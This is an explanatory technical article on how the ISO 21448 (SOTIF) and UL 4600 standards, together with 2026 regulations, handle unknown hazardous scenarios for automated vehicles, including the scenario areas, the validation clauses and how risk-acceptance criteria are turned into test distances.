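# How ISO 21448 (SOTIF) and UL 4600 treat unknown unsafe driving scenarios

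## The two standards, their legal standing and frequency-weighted training

ISO 21448 and UL 4600 are safety standards for road vehicles in which computers perceive the road and make driving decisions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of systems ranging from automatic emergency braking to driverless cars. UL 4600 comes from Underwriters Laboratories (UL), an American standards organisation, and applies only to vehicles that drive without human supervision. Unlike older car-safety standards, both address crashes that a vehicle can cause even when every part works exactly as designed. The hardest part of this problem is unknown hazardous scenarios, which engineers often call "unknown unsafe". These are scenarios in which the system would behave hazardously and which its developer has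 not identified.

### Danger without a broken part

Suppose a car brakes too late because a connector in its camera has come loose. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, covers faults like this. Engineers who follow it carry out a hazard analysis, in which they identify hazards at the level of the whole vehicle and set a safety goal for each. They then design against the hardware failures and systematic failures, including software bugs, that could violate those goals.

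Now suppose the connector is sound and the software runs as written, but the car brakes too late because low sun hides a pedestrian in a pale coat, a combination that nobody who wrote the specification or chose the training images had thought of. The introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) explains why the older standard, ISO 26262, does not reach this case. ISO 26262 covers faults that make a system depart from its intended functionality, which is assumed to be safe. Here the car has no such fault, because it behaved as intended and the intended functionality was itself inadequate.

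ISO 21448 calls the gap a "functional insufficiency". Either the developer left something out of the specification, or a sensor or algorithm performs less well than the task demands. The insufficiency stays dormant until a "triggering condition", a specific condition of the scenario such as the low sun, activates it. Typical causes listed in the standard include failure to perceive the environment correctly, lack of robustness to changes in sensor input or weather, and decisions by the algorithm that other road users do not expect. These factors matter particularly for systems that use machine learning. The standard includes a table showing which standards cover which causes of hazards, and ISO 21448 is the only one listed for the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms.

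One of the standard's examples shows how such hazards combine. A car has a Level 2 highway assistant, which steers and brakes while the driver must keep watching, and a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Under one triggering condition, an insufficiency in the assistant's sensing sends the car along a wrong path. Under a second triggering condition, an insufficiency in the monitoring camera makes it miss an inattentive driver. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver in the same scenario. If each of the three occurred independently on one drive in a thousand, they would coincide on one drive in a billion. A test programme that varied one condition at a time would never produce the crash. Assuming independence may also understate the risk, since the same low sun can impair both the assistant's sensing and the monitoring camera.

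The boundary between ISO 21448 and the functional safety standard, ISO 26262, is partly a matter of convention. ISO concedes that one could read functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but keeps them separate because the countermeasures differ. Both standards cover some hazards, including foreseeable misuse and the effects of weather or other road users. ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks on the vehicle's software. ISO 21448 excludes airbags and stability control because the industry already has trusted methods for testing them.

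A *scenario* is a sequence of traffic scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them, such as a tree falling onto the street 50 metres ahead of the car. The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day, for which the developer specifies that the system works. A robotaxi's ODD might be the surface streets of one city when there is no snow. *Residual risk* is the risk that remains after the developer has taken its safety measures. ISO 21448 requires the absence of *unreasonable* risk rather than zero risk.

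The fourth term is the *safety case*. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular application in a specified environment. The developer writes down why it believes the vehicle is safe, and the reviewer looks for flaws in the reasoning or evidence. A crash test, by contrast, has a fixed procedure and a result that anyone can read off.

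### How the two standards developed

ISO 21448 began in January 2019 as a "publicly available specification", a provisional kind of ISO document. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019) now carries the status "withdrawn". Its target was modest: emergency braking and driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2 of the usual automation scale, as ISO (2019) described it, where a human still supervises. (At Level 3 the car drives itself but may call the driver back. At Level 4 it needs no driver within its ODD, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.)

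The full standard followed in June 2022. Its foreword lists the main changes: the scope now includes all levels of driving automation, the committee reworked the definitions to make the hazard model clearer, and a new Clause 13 covers the period after customers start using the function. Clause 13 matters most for unknown scenarios, because a developer who cannot find every hazard before release needs a way to find the rest afterwards.

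ISO is revising ISO 21448. The catalogue entry for the current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), marks the text as "to be revised", and the second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's project record. The abstract of the second edition, in ISO's *Véhicules routiers — Sécurité de la fonction attendue*, repeats the 2022 scope word for word, so it does not show what the committee means to change. The 2022 edition remains current for now.

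UL 4600 is slightly newer. UL (2020) announced the first edition on 1 April 2020 as its first standard to address autonomous vehicles. The second edition, dated 15 March 2022 (UL, 2022), revised the requirements on the safety case, faults and hazards, and assessment. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) also lists changes to the rules on sensors and object tracking, and a new requirement that an occupant or authorised operator can always get out safely on demand. The third edition, of March 2023, added examples for autonomous trucks. It was still the latest edition in June 2026, when its catalogue entry, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still labelled "Most recent".

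ISO 21448 offers "a general argument framework and guidance", centred on sorting scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. UL 4600 instead centres on the safety case, and developers show conformance through both self-assessment and independent assessment. In the scope statement, UL calls the requirements "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. The standard's lists of hazards and topics are prompts and are expressly incomplete, so design teams have to add whatever their own vehicle and ODD require. The "item" assessed under UL 4600 can include infrastructure, support services and maintenance as well as the vehicle.

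Both standards cover robotaxis, but only ISO 21448 covers the Level 2 highway assistant from the earlier example. ISO 21448 includes the assistant because an inattentive driver is foreseeable misuse, whereas UL 4600 excludes the vigilance of human drivers from its scope.

### What the law requires

Both standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires a company to follow them. Their legal standing therefore depends partly on how far the rules of 2026 require compliance.

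The most important of these come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a United Nations body in Geneva. On 24 June 2026 it adopted two texts on automated driving systems with the same technical content, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* explains that the duplication comes from treaty law. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's vehicle approvals. The United States, Canada and China are not members of that agreement. They belong to a 1998 agreement without mutual recognition, which covers Global Technical Regulation No. 26.

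Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice to governments, United Nations (2026), is dated 30 July and gives the parties to the 1958 agreement six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do (at least 13 of the 62), the regulation is adopted and enters into force when that period ends, which points to about 30 January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an expected wait of roughly one month, which the notice rules out.

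The manufacturer must run an audited safety management system over the whole life of the driving system, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring and reporting once the vehicles are on the road. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer must also produce a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a documented case of claims, arguments and supporting evidence that the authority reviews. UL 4600 uses nearly the same terms. According to the WP.29 session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafters relied more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also stresses that there is no single bright-line performance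 metric.

None of these accounts mentions a separate duty to argue about unknown scenarios or names either standard, though the annexes may do so. The session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records two industry associations telling WP.29 that the regulations rest on a safety case approach and "established international standards", without specifying which. According to the same report, one annex sets out animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists. The drafters therefore listed some hazards in advance, which helps with those people already know can occur on a road.

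Much will depend on what authorities accept as evidence, which is unsettled. A guidance document on this point was still in draft in spring 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation*, 2026). Among the newer papers that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, a British one identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment in the text. A Japanese one proposes a review of systems in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decision, because outsiders can see little of how such a model decides. A Dutch proposal on the management of AI lists ISO 21448 among the industry standards with which the scheme would align.

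The European Union had moved in this direction earlier. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios" and over its lifetime. However, manufacturers can document only the scenarios they have recognized as relevant.

China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a mandatory national standard in August 2026. According to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), it takes effect on 1 July 2027, covers Level 3 and Level 4 systems other than automated parking, and requires manufacturers to improve safety assurance throughout the product's life and to test in simulation, in the field and on the road. The article doesn't mention a safety case, a duty concerning unknown scenarios, ISO 21448 or UL 4600. The standard itself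 may still include a safety case, because China's delegate told a WP.29 working party in January that the national rules build on the draft global regulation and add more detailed provisions.

American federal law is further from any such duty, although the United States voted for the global regulation. On 30 July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) allowed Zoox to commercially deploy robotaxis that do not meet parts of eight federal vehicle standards. Those standards cover matters such as windscreen wipers, rear visibility and brakes, not how well a computer drives. Hunton (2026) reports that NHTSA is only now funding a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first performance standards for automated driving. Hunton's summary of the July measures contains no safety-case requirement and mentions neither ISO 21448 nor UL 4600. NHTSA is also updating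 its voluntary guidance, and the chapters it is considering include "Safety Case". Comments are open until 31 July 2027.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for a statement of safety principles, and the government consulted on a draft from 17 June to 9 September 2026. The final statement will guide ministers in judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely, and the benchmark is again the careful and competent human driver. One principle, that the vehicle should keep control "during unexpected events or rapidly changing conditions", comes close to addressing unknown scenarios. As National Law Review (2026) presents it, this principle covers how the vehicle behaves but does not require the developer to argue why it would behave that way. The article mentions neither a safety case nor the two standards.

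A safety case is becoming a legal requirement in the countries that apply Regulation No. 185. ISO 21448 and UL 4600 remain optional methods for writing one.

### Frequency-weighted training

Why should rare situations be a special weakness of vehicles that learn from data? Part of the answer lies in the way developers usually train a learned component, that is, a part of the driving system whose behaviour comes from data and not from written rules. Training adjusts the component to make its average error over the collected data as small as possible. Textbooks call this empirical risk minimisation. *Frequency-weighted training* is a more descriptive name. If p(s) is the share of the data that scenario s makes up, and L(s) is the loss (the numerical error) that the component incurs in that scenario, training minimises

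total loss = Σ p(s) × L(s),

where the sum runs over all scenarios s in the data.

A rare situation might appear in 1 of 10 million samples and produce 1,000 times the ordinary loss. If the ordinary loss is 1, the rare situation contributes 1,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0001 to an average loss of about 1.0001, or roughly 0.01%. Reducing the loss on everyday driving by 0.01% therefore lowers the average by about as much as solving the rare situation completely.

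The factor of 1,000 is generous. A common loss for a component that classifies objects is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the right answer. An ordinary loss of 0.01 means a probability of 99%. A loss of 10, which is 1,000 times as large, means a probability of about 0.005%, so the component assigns almost all the probability to wrong answers. Even an error that extreme barely changes the sum. The loss also doesn't measure harm. Unless the developer adds a weight for harm, mistaking a pedestrian for a shrub adds the same loss as mistaking a shrub for a pedestrian.

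Weighting by frequency would arguably be sensible if L(s) measured harm. The sum would then be the expected harm, which a regulator would also want to minimise, and a very rare event might deserve only its 0.01% of the loss. But there are many kinds of rare event. If there were 10,000 different situations like the one above, together they would make up only 0.1% of the data but about half of the total loss, a pattern known as a heavy tail. Each situation would contribute only about 0.005% of the loss. Progress in training would then depend on how much learning about one rare situation helps with the others. Where it helps little, the component has to learn each situation from a single example in 10 million.

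In the formula, p(s) is a scenario's share of the recorded data, which can differ from its frequency on the road. If no vehicle has recorded a scenario, its p(s) is zero and it adds nothing to the sum, however large its loss would be. Ordinary test driving has a related bias, because test vehicles encounter scenarios about as often as they occur. A component therefore tends to be tested least on the scenarios it trained on least.

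Developers can correct the weights by collecting more examples of a rare situation, repeating the ones they have, or generating new ones in simulation. Each method effectively replaces p(s) with a larger number. But developers can do this for a particular situation only after someone has identified it.

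## How ISO 21448 sorts scenarios and searches for unknown ones

ISO 21448 sets out a procedure for finding hazardous situations before a vehicle goes on sale. The procedure is based on a model of how a vehicle with no broken parts can cause harm, and on a classification of scenarios by what the developer knows about them.

### From triggering condition to harm

ISO explains the model with an example of automatic emergency braking. A car on a highway brakes because its braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The triggering condition is whatever circumstance led the system to misidentify the sign. The functional insufficiency is a weakness in the braking system, such as perception that is not accurate enough or an algorithm that misclassifies objects. Together they produce *hazardous behaviour*, here braking for no reason. Hazardous behaviour creates a *hazard*, which ISO defines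 as a potential source of harm, such as a collision from behind.

The hazard leads to harm only if another vehicle is close behind and its driver fails to brake in time. Developers therefore need to know how often the car meets the triggering condition and how often a vehicle is close behind, and the two may be linked. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, point out that the 2022 edition requires developers to take this dependence into account. Suppose the triggering condition is a misleading sign, which the car passes once every 1,000 km, and another vehicle is close behind for 10% of its driving. If the two were independent, they would coincide once every 10,000 km. If such signs stand mostly on busy roads, where a vehicle is close behind half the time, they coincide once every 2,000 km.

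The same model applies to single components. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control system whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended until the car comes up behind a slower vehicle on a curved road, which is the triggering condition. ISO calls the component's wrong output an "output insufficiency". It may cause hazardous behaviour by itself, or only when other components also go wrong. With a camera that covered the bend, for example, the car might still slow down in time.

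### The four areas

ISO numbers its four areas of scenarios as follows.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| **Unknown** | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The 2019 edition labelled the columns "safe" and "unsafe".

Suppose the sign in ISO's example is metal and stands on the outside of a bend, so that the car points straight at it for a second or two. Until someone notices the problem, the scenario is in area 3. On a long test drive, the car brakes for no visible reason. Engineers replay the sensor recordings, reproduce the braking on a test track and trace it to the sign. The scenario is now in area 2. The car is as dangerous as before, but the developer can estimate how often the braking occurs and what harm it could do. The engineers then change the system so that the camera must confirm what the radar detects. If tests show that the car no longer brakes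 for the sign, the scenario moves to area 1.

Some scenarios stay in area 2. In an annex to the 2019 edition, ISO works through the example of a radar-based braking system that reacts to manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans. The developer limits how hard and how long the system may brake, then tests the known causes of false braking on a track, in simulation or on long drives. The only cause that remains is a moving beverage can. ISO accepts this scenario on the assumption that a can rarely moves in front of a car, but gives no figure for how rarely.

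The 2019 edition set the goal of making area 3 as small as possible "with an acceptable level of effort". In the 2022 edition, as Reichenbächer and colleagues paraphrase it, the developer must reduce the probability that unknown scenarios cause hazardous behaviour to an acceptable level. The new goal is stricter as worded, since a developer could previously point to the effort it had made. The practical difference is smaller, because the 2019 edition already required evidence from testing that the function posed no unreasonable risk in real use.

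No developer can fill in the bottom row of the table for its own system, because listing a scenario from area 3 would move it to area 2. The 2019 edition therefore described the areas as a "mental model" for organising the document and made no further use of area 4.

### From specification to release

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) summarises the 2022 edition clause by clause. The table below follows that summary and fills in some inputs from the 2019 text. An acceptance criterion defines when risk is not unreasonable, and a validation target is a test result used to argue that the criterion is met.

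| Clause | What the developer starts from | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 5. Specification and design | The intended function and the findings of earlier rounds | A description of the system, its known limitations and the countermeasures |
| 6. Hazards | The specification | Hazardous behaviours, their consequences and acceptance criteria |
| 7. Insufficiencies and triggering conditions | Hazards, known weak points and field experience | Possible triggering conditions and a judgement on the system's response |
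| 8. Functional modifications | Responses that are not acceptable | Changes or restrictions, which lead back to Clause 5 |
| 9. Test strategy | Acceptance criteria and the analysis from Clause 7 | Test methods and validation targets |
| 10. Known scenarios | The test strategy and the scenarios in area 2 | Test results and the residual risk from known scenarios |
| 11. Unknown scenarios | The test strategy and the results of Clause 10 | An evaluation of the residual risk from unknown scenarios |
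| 12. Release | The records from all earlier clauses | A recommendation for or against release |

To claim compliance, a developer has to achieve the objectives in each clause and document how it did so, but it can largely choose its methods. In the 2019 edition, only the objectives were binding, and ISO presented everything else as a collection teams could choose from.

Clause 5 requires the specification to include the limitations that engineers already know about. In one of ISO's examples, a detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the detection because the person is moving too fast for a pedestrian. The countermeasure is a second braking system with its own sensors and processing.

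In Clause 6, the developer considers what could happen if the vehicle behaved wrongly, without yet asking why it would. A behaviour needs no further attention if every hazard it creates is either generally controllable or harmless. Unwanted braking does need attention because it can cause a rear-end collision, and the developer can conclude this without having thought of road signs as a possible cause. A car has only a few basic ways of behaving dangerously, such as braking without cause, failing to brake or steering the wrong way, but the circumstances that could cause them are practically endless. A developer can therefore know the hazard in a scenario that is still unknown. Betschinske and colleagues add that the hazard analysis is explicitly not limited to the system's ODD.

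In Clause 7, the developer searches for unknown scenarios by analysis. The 2019 edition describes two searches that can run in parallel. In one, engineers start from a component's known weakness and look for scenarios that would expose it. In the other, they start from road conditions and foreseeable misuse and ask how each would affect the system. ISO suggests categories to consider, including weather, glare, interference from other vehicles' radar, construction sites and people driving the wrong way. Some examples are specific, such as a heavy woollen coat that affects an ultrasonic sensor.

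Engineers can also use general safety analysis methods such as a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words like "too late" or "too much" to each function and asks what would follow. The 2022 edition also allows them to use records from accidents and other field experience. ISO calls a triggering condition "potential" until the developer has established that it can contribute to hazardous behaviour.

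The developer then judges whether the system's response is acceptable. The 2019 edition required that the probability of a hazardous event be below the target value and that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a particular vehicle. Suppose that, in a fleet of one million cars driving 40 km a day each, 100 cars pass the misleading sign once a day and brake every time. The drivers of those 100 cars experience false braking every day, even though the fleet average of one false braking per 400,000 km may look tolerable.

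Under Clause 8, a developer that has found an unacceptable scenario can improve the system with a better sensor, a different sensor position, a second type of sensor or a better algorithm. It can also restrict the function. ISO's examples include a lane-keeping system that intervenes less when it cannot clearly detect the lane, and a car that continues with reduced authority, using radar and other sensors, when the afternoon sun blinds its camera. Other options are to have the system hand control to the driver and to make misuse less likely through better warnings or monitoring.

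Restricting the function can be quicker than solving the underlying problem. If its cars' perception fails in snow, a robotaxi company can specify that they do not drive in snow. But the restriction works only if the car or somebody else recognises the condition in time. A car that cannot detect when low sun has blinded its camera will not switch to its radar. At Level 4, the system also cannot hand over control and must itself bring the car to a state of reduced risk.

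Any modification may have side effects. Limiting braking force reduces the consequences of a false alarm, but it could leave the car braking too weakly for a real obstacle. The developer therefore has to estimate the effect on the intended function, update the specification and repeat the analysis.

Clauses 9 and 10 require the test strategy to cover the relevant scenarios sufficiently and the developer to justify the methods it chooses. The developer may use simulation, a test track, public roads or a mixture. *ISO 21448 SOTIF*, an assessment by a study group at the industry association ASAM, criticised a committee draft of the standard for giving no details on how to combine these kinds of test.

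Under Clause 10, engineers verify the sensing, planning algorithm and actuators, and then the integrated vehicle, against known scenarios. They can feed the system inputs they expect to trigger hazardous behaviour. According to the 2019 guidance, they should rerun the tests on every release for any trigger that caused hazardous behaviour, so that a software update does not bring the problem back.

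The second search for unknown scenarios, in Clause 11, relies on testing. The 2019 edition lists 12 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, and *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a literature review, counts 16 suggested methods in the standard. Some methods, such as long-term tests with one vehicle or a fleet, rely on unexpected situations arising as the car drives. In others, engineers look for problems deliberately. They can guess from experience where the system is likely to fail, explore unusual real-world scenarios, or vary the parameters of a scenario systematically or at random. They can also feed the system strange inputs, such as flipped camera images or radar echoes from objects that do not exist.

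A test that is good at finding hazards may be poor at measuring how common they are. If engineers drive 1,000 km at night in heavy rain and record five hazardous events, they learn a lot about the system's weaknesses, but they cannot conclude that ordinary driving produces five such events per 1,000 km. If rainy nights make up 1% of driving, the events found there add about one per 20,000 km to the overall rate. Under ISO's 2019 guidance, developers may emphasise challenging scenarios but are also expected to represent their statistical relevance, which requires data on how often each condition occurs. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, argue that only customers' own vehicles can supply sufficiently representative data, and they are developing a method to extract scenario frequencies from these data.

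Under Clause 12, reviewers examine the records and recommend whether to release the function. The 2019 edition offered three outcomes: acceptance, conditional acceptance and rejection. Full acceptance required sufficient testing with no observed unintended behaviour that could lead to a hazardous event. If testers had observed such behaviour, the developer needed evidence that the risk was still not unreasonable. A short test is less likely than a long one to reveal such behaviour, so the recommendation depends heavily on how much testing counts as sufficient.

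### Unknown factors and unknown combinations

What these methods can find depends on why a scenario is unknown. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review based on the 2019 edition, treats a scenario as a combination of factors such as heavy rain, glare, a slippery surface and a car cutting in. A critical scenario can then be unknown because it contains a factor nobody has considered, or because nobody has considered that combination of familiar factors.

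Simulation is a good way to find combinations, but there are far too many to test them all. Twenty factors with five possible values each give 5^20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. ISO's 2019 edition mentions combinatorial testing as a way to reduce the effort. Engineers choose tests so that every pair of values occurs together at least once, which takes at least 25 tests in this example. Covering every group of three values takes at least 125. These numbers are manageable, but a suite designed around pairs can easily miss a hazard that needs three conditions at once, like the failure of the highway assistant and its driver-monitoring camera.

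Random sampling can reach larger combinations of factors by chance. ISO 34502, a related standard on scenario-based safety evaluation, has an annex on constrained random testing for identifying unknown critical scenarios (ISO, 2022). Engineers still have to decide which factors to vary. If the simulator contains no metal signs on bends, sampling will not reveal that they cause false braking.

Much of the work on test cases has the same limitation. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a common sequence in which developers define the ODD, identify triggering conditions, build scenarios around them and derive concrete tests. Tests derived this way mainly show how the system handles triggering conditions that developers have already identified. The review also cites attempts to generate unknown hazardous scenarios directly.

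Engineers usually need data from the road to find a factor that nobody has listed. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) proposes a statistical method for using such data, which starts from a model of how perception should perform under known conditions. If engineers test 1,000 similar scenes against the model at the 5% significance level, they would expect about 50 to look abnormal by chance. A clear excess suggests another triggering condition, which the engineers add to the model. But an excess appears only when a problem recurs, so a condition that occurs once in the recordings would probably go unnoticed.

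### How finely to describe a scenario

To sort scenarios into known and unknown, a developer needs a way to decide when two situations count as the same scenario. Suppose a child in a yellow raincoat runs across a wet street. The scenario is known if the developer's catalogue contains "pedestrian crosses the road", but it may well be unknown if the catalogue distinguishes adults from children, dry roads from wet ones and coats by colour.

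ISO's definitions allow a scenario to be described in fine detail or very broadly. Each scene in a scenario can include the weather, the lighting, the shape of the road, every other road user and even the car's own tyre pressure. No two moments on the road match in all these details, so a developer who recorded everything would find only new scenarios on each drive, and area 3 (unknown hazardous scenarios) could never shrink. If the descriptions were very broad, a few tests would make almost all traffic count as known scenarios.

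Broad descriptions are the more dangerous choice. A developer might test 1,000 pedestrian crossings without a failure and enter "pedestrian crosses the road" in area 1. If one pedestrian in 10,000 is a child in a yellow raincoat, there is a 90% chance that the tests included no such child. If the perception system fails to recognise these children, the developer will have recorded an unidentified hazard as "known, not hazardous". The four areas have no separate category for a scenario that the developer wrongly believes to be safe.

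Fixing the road-sign problem raises the same difficulty. The developer might then move only that sign to area 1, or all signs on bends, or all metal objects beside the road. The tests support the broader claims only as far as the engineers varied the sign, the bend and the object.

A reasonable rule would be that a description is detailed enough if the system behaves in essentially the same way in every situation that fits it. For software built from written rules, an engineer can often check this by reading the code. If no rule uses colour, the colour of a coat cannot affect the decision. A learned component has no such rules to read, and it may respond to colour, texture or the background behind the child. To choose the right level of description, the developer would have to know which details change the system's behaviour, but finding those details is one of the purposes of the search.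 In practice, engineers can begin with broad categories and divide them when a failure shows that a detail matters. This improves the catalogue over time, but only after failures have occurred.

The method of Reichenbächer and colleagues shows why it matters how a scenario is described. They first describe traffic in words, for example as a vehicle that cuts in and then slows down. They acknowledge that this reveals little about how critical the situation is, because it leaves out speeds and distances. To distinguish a cut-in 50 metres ahead from one 5 metres ahead, they add mathematical curves that reproduce each vehicle's position along and across the lane. Their project concentrates on how road users move and does not investigate detailed modelling of the environment for simulating sensors, so such a database could include the child's path across the street but not the raincoat.

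### The number of scenarios and the amount of risk

A diagram of the four areas can also give a misleading impression of progress. Reichenbächer and colleagues note that the 2022 edition explicitly uses the size of an area to represent the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. Risk also depends on the probability and severity of harm. Under the less careful 2019 edition, developers were to argue that areas 2 and 3 were "sufficiently small" and that the residual risk was therefore acceptable.

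An example shows why that inference fails. Suppose area 3 contains 100 scenarios of equal severity, of which 99 each occur once in a billion kilometres and one occurs once in a million. If the developer finds and fixes the 99 rarer ones, area 3 shrinks by 99%, but about 91% of the risk remains. The count also depends on how finely the developer describes scenarios. Dividing one pedestrian scenario into ten by coat colour adds nine scenarios without changing how dangerous the road is.

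One can defend the standard by saying that the areas only organise the work and that the acceptance criteria are the quantitative part. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* notes that the standard gives no figures for the number or probability of hazardous scenarios. Such figures would vary by function and market anyway. In the procedure that Betschinske and colleagues derive from the standard, the developer sets a criterion for each hazardous behaviour and evaluates each one separately. A limit on unwanted braking per kilometre covers every instance, whatever triggered it. The rate of unwanted braking also does not depend on how many scenarios engineers divide traffic into.

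This answers the objection about counting well, and it removes much of the difficulty about description too, as long as the developer can measure the rate. It helps less with finding and repairing hazards, because an overall rate does not identify the scenarios behind it. A low average can also hide a concentrated risk, such as a sign that makes the same car brake every morning, and the separate check in Clause 7 guards against such risks only once the developer knows the trigger. A scenario that never comes up in testing adds no events to the measured rate, but a long enough test can still put an upper limit on how common all such scenarios are together, provided that the test drives resemble the way customers will use the vehicle.

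## How ISO 21448 sets an acceptable residual risk

To use a long test drive as evidence of acceptable risk, a developer has to decide how rare hazardous behaviour must be and how far the car must drive to demonstrate this. ISO 21448 sets neither number. It lists principles for deriving a limit on the rate of hazardous behaviour, and one of its annexes shows how to calculate a test distance from that limit.

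### Four rationales for accepting a risk

The first rationale is *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). The developer keeps adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would far outweigh the harm it would prevent, and supports this with a study of which further measures are feasible. The acceptable level of risk can therefore fall over time. For example, if a cheap new sensor would halve the risk, a car without it may no longer be acceptable.

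*Minimal endogenous mortality* (MEM) starts from the death rate of the healthiest age group, older children and young teenagers, and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction of that rate. European railway engineers traditionally put the rate at 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year and allow a single system one-twentieth of it, or 1 death per 100,000 people a year. If each person rides 15,000 km a year, that limit equals one death per 1.5 billion km.

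Under *positive risk balance* (PRB), the vehicle must cause less harm than human drivers do. The last rationale, GAMAB (a French abbreviation), requires a new system to be at least as good overall as comparable systems already in use.

The choice of rationale can considerably change how much risk is acceptable. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024, Safety-Critical Systems eJournal) gives the American average as about one death per 74 million miles, or 120 million km. A developer who only had to match that average could accept roughly ten times as many deaths per kilometre as under the railway version of MEM. The comparison is rough because the American figure also counts people outside the car.

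ISO 21448 permits other rationales too, though Betschinske and colleagues know of only one in the literature, "Effectively No Fleet Incidents". They describe all of these rationales as quantitative, but Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that the standard also permits qualitative acceptance criteria, and that none of its clauses on hazards, triggering conditions and test strategy requires the developer to quantify risk. Aviation guidance, by contrast, sets a limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. This freedom under ISO 21448 has legal consequences in Germany, where, according to Putze and colleagues, the approval rules for autonomous driving functions treat compliance with the standard as enough to show a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

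Putze and colleagues also found that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although other definitions depend on the term. They propose defining it as behaviour of the function that can lead to a hazard. Developers who want to count such events must still decide whether, for example, a light touch of the brakes for a tenth of a second is unwanted braking, and the measured rate depends on the threshold they choose.

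### From collision statistics to a test distance

The example in Annex C concerns automatic emergency braking. The contents list of ISO (2022) labels the annex "informative", so it offers guidance but imposes no requirements. The 2019 edition, ISO (2019), already had an annex on the same subject, the acceptable rate of false alarms in emergency braking.

The example compares the braking system with human drivers. Unwanted braking by the system must be no more frequent than the rear-end collisions that humans cause. The developer first calculates the average distance between such collisions:

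B = M / A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles in the market drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. Suppose a country's vehicles drive 700 billion km a year and have 140,000 rear-end collisions. Then B is 5 million km. ISO suggests using the highest plausible value of M and the lowest plausible value of A, which makes B longer and the requirement stricter.

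The developer can then apply a safety factor. With a factor of 2, the acceptable rate A_H becomes one unwanted braking per 10 million km. Another factor, smaller than 1, adjusts for collisions in the statistics where the driver in front had a good reason to brake.

Betschinske and colleagues interpret the comparison as a form of positive risk balance and note two simplifications. The example treats every unwanted braking as if it caused a collision, which is too strict. It also ignores that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision, which is too lenient. For example, if humans cause 1,000 collisions and the system would prevent 400 of them, the criterion still permits 1,000 unwanted brakings. If one in ten of these brakings leads to a collision, the system causes 100 collisions and prevents 400. If all of them do, it causes 600 more than it prevents.

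To get from the acceptable rate to a distance, ISO assumes that unwanted brakings follow a Poisson distribution. This means that they occur independently of one another, at a constant average rate, and never two at once. If the true rate is exactly A_H, the probability of driving a distance τ without any event is e^(−A_H × τ). The developer chooses τ so that this probability is no more than α, the risk of passing an unsafe system by luck:

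τ = −ln(α) / A_H.

For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. The car must therefore drive, without an event, about three times the acceptable average distance between events. In the emergency-braking example, that is 30 million km.

ISO writes the same formula with α as the confidence, so that τ = −ln(1 − α) / A_H. Someone who put a confidence of 0.95 into the first formula would stop far too early, after about 500,000 km.

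If the criterion is one event per 100 million miles, the same order of magnitude as the American rate of fatal crashes, the test must cover about 300 million miles with no event. The developer can also decide beforehand to allow one or more events, but this makes the test longer. The table shows the distances at 95% confidence and the chance that a good system passes.

| Events allowed | Required distance (million miles) | Chance of passing if the system is twice as safe as required | Chance of passing if it is ten times as safe |
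|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 | 39% | 97% |

A car that is only slightly safer than the criterion requires will probably fail the shortest test, and it has to be far safer to have a good chance of passing.

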